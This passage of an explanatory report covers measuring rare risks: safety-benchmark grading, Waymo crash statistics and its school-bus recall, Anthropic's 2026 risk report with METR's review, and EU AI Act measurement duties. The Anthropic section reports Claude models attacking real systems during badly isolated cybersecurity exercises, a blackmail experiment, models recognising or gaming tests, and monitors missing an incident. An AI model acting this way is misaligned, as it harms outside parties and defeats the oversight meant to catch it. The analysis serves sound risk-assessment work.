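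SPINE's results also depend on an imperfect grader. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every answer, including its own, and a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample of 100. The test ends at the first apparent collapse, so a longer conversation gives the judge more chances to record one by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of sound answers would record a collapse in 22% of 25-turn conversations in which every answer was sound. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged none of GPT-5.6 Terra's answers on stereotypes in the first five turns, so its error rate there was probably lower than 1%, but false alarms could still account for part of the 20%.

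SPINE also doesn't test whether models refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's claim that Astra improves on both safety and helpfulness therefore still needs to be tested by someone outside the company, who chooses the prompts and graders and measures both on the same models.

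## Driverless cars: measuring harms too rare to test for

OpenAI can test a chatbot on thousands of dangerous requests before releasing it, but road deaths are too rare for the maker of a driverless car to do anything similar. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles of driving. A developer therefore learns how often its cars kill people mainly after the cars are on public roads.

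The best-documented example is Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Unlike most of its competitors, Waymo publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### Progress against caution

The software that chooses a driverless car's path is called the *planner*. It predicts what other road users will do, considers several manoeuvres and picks the one with the best score. In a much simplified planner, the score for turning across traffic might be

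seconds saved − w × probability of a collision,

where w is the number of seconds of delay that the developer would accept to avoid one collision. Suppose that turning now saves 10 seconds and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. The car turns if w is below 10 million and waits if w is above it. The choice of w fixes the car's operating point between progress and caution.

Waymo's early cars were very cautious. When one reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another driver, it always let the other driver go first, as the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalls in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). During 2025, Waymo made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive". SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that they began to roll forward at crosswalks before a pedestrian had finished crossing. The Wall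 Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they also began to cross a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck. Police near San Francisco stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo told Bindley that it had not designed the cars to bend the rules, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

Waymo had expected to give up some safety for this assertiveness. In Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, a Waymo manager says there was no trade-off, because other drivers can predict an assertive car more easily. If he is right, the new style is better than the old one, with no loss of safety. Outsiders can't check this because Waymo's published crash rates combine both styles.

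### The school buses

Progress and caution did conflict in one specific situation. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software followed this rule, but it also tried not to block priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, explains how the two aims collided:

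1. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do.
2. After stopping for a school bus, a car with the new software sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way.
3. It then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo changed the software in November to prioritise staying stopped for school buses, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

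Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped correctly and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Testing the planner alone would not have revealed the assistant's error.

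In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### What zero accidents can show

Months without a citation are encouraging, but how much they prove depends on how many school buses the cars met. The calculation is simple. Suppose a car makes n independent attempts at something, each with the same probability p of an accident. The chance of no accident at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

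(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. To show that the turn in the earlier example has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, it would need 3 million such turns without a collision.

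The rule also works for miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied it to the US traffic death rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95% confidence (2.996 divided by 1.09, times 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

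A fleet that has had deaths needs to drive many more miles to demonstrate its safety than one with none. If its true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing any improvement. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety and that regulations will have to adapt.

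### Injuries in 271 million miles

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they can support firmer conclusions. To compare a driverless fleet with human drivers, an analyst multiplies the human crash rate by the fleet's mileage, which gives the number of crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. For rare, independent events, the actual count follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If the expected count is 100, the actual count will usually be between 80 and 120.

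Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The latest peer-reviewed paper it cites for this method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmark was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

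The latest data release, which covers all 271.3 million miles, shows the same pattern. The intervals in the table are based on the rounded counts and don't include any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
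| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large. Treating the human rate as exact has little effect on sampling uncertainty, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. But the intervals don't include the error that a badly chosen benchmark would introduce.

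The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), uses crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive). Sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 60% to 76% for this reduction. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in the company's own figures.

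### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are the most important tail risk here, but the evidence on them is much weaker. IIHS found no fatal crash in the reports to December 2024. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a fatal crash shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, and that limit is several times the human rate.

Waymo's newer figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. Any or all of the three crashes in the table's first row could have been fatal. Waymo also leaves a crash out of that row until it obtains the police report, so the final count could be higher.

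If human drivers have 1.26 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, driverless cars that are only as safe would have an 8% chance of no fatal crashes in 200 million miles and a 3.3% chance of none in 271.3 million. At RAND's human rate of 1.09, the chance of none in 271.3 million miles is 5.2%, so driving that far without a fatal crash would still be about 4 million miles short of RAND's target. The next table shows how much a few fatal crashes would change the conclusion.

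| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 238 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 376 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 500 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 615 million |

Waymo could already claim a rate below 1.26 with no fatal crashes, but not with even one. Yet even if it had reduced fatal crashes by 82%, as it has injury crashes, it would have had a 46% chance of at least one by now. Its cars covered roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace their total would pass 500 million in a little over a year.

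The figure of 1.26 is also only a rough benchmark for Waymo. National rates include rural roads, which have more deaths per mile than city roads. They may also count deaths or crashes, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. According to Waymo, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate with the crash rate would make its cars look about 1.8 times worse than they are.

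Waymo also cites a simulation of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but it can't reveal deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

### Is the comparison fair?

The benchmark depends heavily on where people drive. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour for these streets. The results also don't apply to driving in snow, and they provide little evidence about freeways.

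Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% in police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The two figures measure different outcomes, but the choice of benchmark may also help to explain the large gap. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, which would understate the reduction if Waymo's cars drive mostly in the busiest districts.

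**Unreported crashes.** By a national estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

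Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by reading each report and judging whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers would have had to miss about 140 Waymo crashes to erase the difference between Waymo and human drivers. They say they can't keep using this method as the number of reports grows.

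In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to read the crash reports from every US operator and found that the usual signs of a serious crash can be misleading. For example, operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. In 791 crashes only the operator's car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which it regards as a legal question. It is easier to establish which vehicle hit the other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, a rate that abrupt braking might have increased.

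Assessors should be careful about judging blame from an operator's account of a crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points implied that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The output of Jang's language model, based on the operators' descriptions, matched this in only seven of them.

**Empty cars.** About half of driverless crashes happen with no passenger in the car, so fewer people can get hurt. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone:

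| Vehicle | Crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless, all | 28% |
| Driverless, with passengers | 44% |
| Human-driven | 66% |

Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between the first and last rows. That result concerns how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is convincing for the overall result, although some of the reduction in injuries must still come from empty seats.

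**Software changes.** Waymo's totals combine every version of its software since driverless service began. Each new version might have a different crash rate, so strictly the count of miles should restart with each one. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in three months of mid-2026, too few for a useful estimate of the death rate. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data would weaken every comparison, and that it evaluates each release separately before deployment. But the August 2025 release went through that evaluation and still introduced the school-bus fault.

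A pooled crash rate can't reveal a fault that appears only in rare situations, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus. The incidents covered by the recall caused no collisions, so they added nothing to the crash count, and even a few injuries would barely have changed a total of 183. An assessor needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

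There are other such situations besides school buses. In May 2026, Waymo filed another recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating whether a Waymo was cautious enough near a school in Santa Monica, where it hit a child in January 2026 and caused minor injuries.

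### What regulators do with the figures

US carmakers don't need federal approval of a car's driving ability before they put it on the road, but NHTSA watches for defects afterwards. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. An amendment in June 2025 raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most operators. IIHS considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

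NHTSA can also seek a recall without showing that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo still had to fix the school-bus fault despite its 95% reduction in serious crashes. This approach is sensible for rare situations because the regulator can act on a pattern of near misses instead of waiting for enough injuries to change an average.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. In October 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise had driven too few miles for a statistical comparison to justify or rule out the suspension.

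Permit holders have also given the Commission mileage figures that the federal order doesn't require. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used them in 2024 to compare early driverless cars with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, although Waymo's driverless pilot had covered only about a million miles there.

Britain has chosen a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and the roads safer overall. In June 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. At that time, it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

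The average driver and the careful driver could be very different benchmarks. Suppose, to use invented figures, that careless, drunk or exhausted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 40% of the injury crashes. The careful drivers' injury-crash rate is then two-thirds of the average, so a car with 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver has 73% fewer than a careful one. Waymo would still be much safer than a careful driver, but a car only 20% safer than the average driver would be less safe than a careful one.

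The real figures are hard to obtain because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo compares its software with a simulated driver who is always alert. It also cites an insurance study that compared its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars. People who drive newer cars don't necessarily drive carefully, so a British assessor would still have to decide how a careful driver behaves in each situation, such as how long they wait behind a school bus.

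## Anthropic's risk report and its outside review: risk without a measured frequency

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, worries most about a catastrophe caused by a model acting against its developers' intentions. This has never happened, so Anthropic can't measure its frequency the way Waymo can divide its crashes by its miles. In August 2026, Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the risk from its models, as of 15 July, was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this conclusion in October. It agreed with the rating but found the supporting argument inadequate.

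### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model is *misaligned* if its internal reasoning could affect its behaviour in ways that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it to follow. The misalignment section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. It considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or corrupting the training data of later models.

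For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic defines

risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. Anthropic rates each kind in words.

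| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic offers several kinds of evidence for the "very unlikely" rating. It found no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to notice. Anthropic also examined how it had trained the current models and tested their behaviour.

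Most of this evidence depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to be able to hide misaligned behaviour from the company's checks. If they could, a clean record would prove little. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique by the blogger thezvi, these judgements together implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The previous rating was "very low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating.

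### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions.

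METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If the next model is much more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing may no longer apply, even if Anthropic's safeguards are as good as before.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

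METR (2026) had already questioned the methods in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how reliably the company's tests would reveal misalignment in a model that could detect it was being tested.

METR had far more access when it reviewed another part of the August report, on the automation of AI research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

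Giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's work on the pace of Anthropic's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the data could have helped competitors. Critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Bank examiners work under much stricter standards of independence than METR does.

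### How much a passed test is worth

Even if Anthropic runs millions of tests, it can't turn the number of passes into a probability of catastrophe, partly because the harm has never occurred. Suppose that none of 481 million sessions with a model contributed to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about one catastrophe per 160 million sessions. At ten billion sessions a year, that limit would still allow about 60 catastrophes annually.

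Even that calculation assumes that the sessions are a random sample of future use, which safety tests aren't, because testers choose situations likely to expose faults. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs, but the researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) points out that this rate doesn't describe everyday use. Several later models scored zero on the same test, but Anthropic warned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results.

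A model may also behave differently when it takes a situation for a test. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters:

P(misaligned, given a pass) = P(misaligned) × P(pass, if misaligned) / P(pass).

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 models, or 5%, are misaligned. A misaligned model passes the tests 60% of the time and an aligned one 99% of the time, so 300 misaligned models and 9,405 aligned ones pass. Of these 9,705 models, 3.1% are misaligned, so passing lowers the probability that a model is misaligned only from 5% to 3.1%.

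If a misaligned model passes only 5% of the time, 25 misaligned models pass and the probability falls to about 0.3%. The aligned models perform identically in both cases. An assessor should therefore ask how often a misaligned model would pass, because the number of tests a model has passed doesn't show this.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 5%, which is invented. An assessor who starts at 20% ends at about 13% after a pass on the weaker tests and 1.2% after a pass on the stronger ones. Failing is much more informative than passing. Even with the weaker tests, 200 misaligned models and 95 aligned ones fail, so a model that fails has a 68% chance of being misaligned.

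*Test awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make a strong test weak. Suppose a test catches 95% of the misaligned models that mistake it for a real situation, while those that recognise it behave well and pass. If 58% recognise it, the share of misaligned models that pass rises from 5% to 60%. Even if only 10% recognise it, the probability that a model that passes is misaligned rises from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

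More tests may not help either. If a misaligned model had an independent 60% chance of passing each test, ten passes in a row would lower the probability that the model is misaligned from 5% to about 0.04%. But if the same 60% of misaligned models recognise every test, they will pass all ten, and the probability will fall only to about 3%.

A developer could estimate the pass rate by training some models to be misaligned and counting how many the tests catch. A small sample again leaves the estimate imprecise. If the tests catch all of ten such models, the true pass rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that it is below 5%, the tests would have to catch 59 out of 59. The estimate also has shift uncertainty, because a deliberately misaligned model may be easier to catch than one whose misalignment arose by accident.

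thezvi argues that test awareness undermines Anthropic's tests more than the company accepts, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned. Training may also have fitted the models to the tests, a concern that Claude itself raised in a review printed in Anthropic's report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about the whole industry. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

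### Reckless models in badly isolated tests

Events in 2026 showed that Anthropic's tests could miss serious problems. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside company had built the exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target to find hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

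Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used what it obtained from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it identified its surroundings as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the episode from various points.

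Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When it edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model continued to attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly.

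This is evidence of misalignment, but not of the kind the risk report is mainly about. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to conceal what they did. thezvi objects that the report's eight routes focus on deliberate harm, when a model that damages real systems while pursuing an assigned task could also do great harm. A "low" rating for catastrophic misalignment therefore does not cover recklessness in general.

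Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added one. In simulated versions, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

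Both newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An assessor who knows that a model recognises tests still doesn't know whether the test results overstate or understate its danger in use, because the model might behave worse when it thinks nothing is real or better when it thinks it is being watched. Anthropic says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

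### Incidents give a count, not a rate

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A fourth came to light in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as severe. The apparent incident rate depends almost entirely on which transcripts are included in the total.

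| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs, because one incident involved four | The same 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

None of these figures measures how often Claude attacks real systems in ordinary use. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity or reason to attack anything, so including them makes the rate look tiny. The 141,006 runs are closer to the situation that caused the incidents, but many probably lacked the combination of an open connection and an unsolvable task. The simulations reproduce that combination, and Mythos 5's rate in them was 80%. Safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the tests would also have blocked some of the behaviour in its released products.

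To estimate the risk to the public, an assessor would need to know how often people use Claude in situations where it could do similar damage, and how many of those situations lead to it. A company's list of disclosed incidents provides neither figure. If the number of disclosed incidents doubles in a year, the models may have become more likely to do damage, people may be using them twice as much, or the company may be searching more thoroughly for incidents.

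The count can also be too low. The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and stayed undiscovered for about seven months. thezvi notes that Anthropic overlooked the first three until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records, and asks whether the company would notice the worse behaviour that its report assumes it would notice. Anthropic has since improved its monitoring. But when it tried new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the fact, they caught three of the incidents and missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the four.

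### Putting numbers on the risk

Test results can't provide a probability, so any figure has to rest partly on judgement. In *expert elicitation*, an analyst asks specialists for their probabilities, usually separately at first, and then combines or compares them. In a *causal model*, the analyst divides the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimates a probability for each one. Anthropic's formula is structured like a causal model but uses words instead of numbers.

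Suppose several experts give these invented estimates for one AI model over a year.

| Step | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is severely misaligned | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| If so, it attempts something catastrophic | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| If it does, safeguards fail | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Catastrophe (all three multiplied) | 0.005% | 0.075% | 1.5% |

The highest result is 300 times the lowest, although no step has a range wider than a factor of ten. Publishing only the middle figure would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

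The steps may also depend on one another. Anthropic says its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if a model had severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. thezvi disagrees, because a model that had escaped detection would probably get past the safeguards too. If safeguards fail 80% of the time against such a model, instead of 25%, the middle result rises to 0.24%. Experts have to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have already happened, which they can easily forget when they estimate the steps separately.

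Published opinions are hard to compare without numbers. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier. Christiano was talking about future events and Anthropic about the models it had in July, so the two may not disagree. But "reasonable" could mean 5% or 30%, so readers can't tell how far apart the two would be on the same question.

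Critics reply that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine the pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about it. This objection is strong against a single figure given without reasoning, but weaker against a causal model, which sets out the pathway and assumptions so that critics can challenge each one.

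Others argue that AI risk probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, has some sympathy with this view, because scientific standards of evidence allow people with very different starting beliefs to agree. She disagrees with the critics about the risk itself, and points out that science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. A regulator that waits for the same standard of proof about AI may act too late.

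A range can still be useful to a regulator that has set a limit. If the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, the middle estimate in the table is within it and the highest is 15 times the limit. The regulator can't approve the model with confidence, but it can see where better evidence would help most. The widest range is for the first step, whether the model is misaligned, and the developer could narrow it by measuring how often misaligned models pass its tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can make their own estimates instead of relying on the investigators' judgement.

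## The EU AI Act and the combining of measurements into one verdict

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the risk from many AI systems to be acceptable but sets no numerical limit. Companies, standards bodies and national authorities therefore have to decide what counts as acceptable and how to combine separate measurements of accuracy, fairness and other properties into one verdict.

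The Act's main measurement duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include systems that screen job applicants or estimate whether someone can repay a loan, and AI in medical devices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, usually assesses its own compliance. Some systems also need approval from a *notified body*, an outside organisation officially authorised to check products. National authorities monitor systems already on the market and can impose fines in the millions of euros.

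### What providers must measure and record

Article 9 of the Act covers risk, Article 15 covers accuracy, and Annex IV lists what the provider must document. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left these three provisions unchanged.

Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the risk that remains, called the *residual risk*, must be "judged to be acceptable" both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

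A system can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Suppose a provider sets a limit of 1% a year for the chance of serious harm, and its system has ten independent hazards with a chance of 0.5% each. Every hazard is within the limit, but the chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is 4.9%. A system can also fail because a single hazard is unacceptable, even if its total risk is low.

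Article 9 also requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The IDx-DR trial set its thresholds in advance too, but an outside company kept the results from the maker, which Article 9 doesn't require. A provider could therefore choose its threshold after seeing the results, and an assessor would struggle to prove it.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission defines accuracy broadly, as the system's ability to perform its task, not as the share of correct predictions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider chooses the metrics and must declare the results in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't mention error bars, so a provider could declare an accuracy of 90% after testing 100 cases without reporting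 that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation, which must cover:

- what the provider designed the system to optimise
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions chosen to meet the Act's requirements
- the metrics, and why they suit this system
- overall accuracy, and accuracy for the particular groups on whom people will use the system
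- possible discriminatory effects, with dated and signed test reports
- any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance

An assessor should be able to learn the system's objective and the reasons for its operating point from these documents. They may not show the trade-off frontier, because Annex IV doesn't explicitly require results for models the provider rejected or never tried. Upstart could have fully described its existing model under these headings without finding the fairer alternative that its Monitor found. The documentation is meant for authorities and notified bodies, so a customer may see only the declared accuracy. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

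A provider needs data on characteristics such as ethnicity to measure discrimination, but EU law normally restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a allows providers to process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An outside assessor may therefore be unable to repeat the provider's fairness measurements, which makes the original test reports more important.

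### What is a probabilistic threshold?

The Act doesn't define the term, which could mean at least two things. It could be a cut-off in the system's own output, such as rejecting loan applicants with more than a 20% chance of default. The provider would then only have to choose the cut-off before testing. Or it could be a level of performance that the system must reach with a stated degree of confidence, which would require much more evidence.

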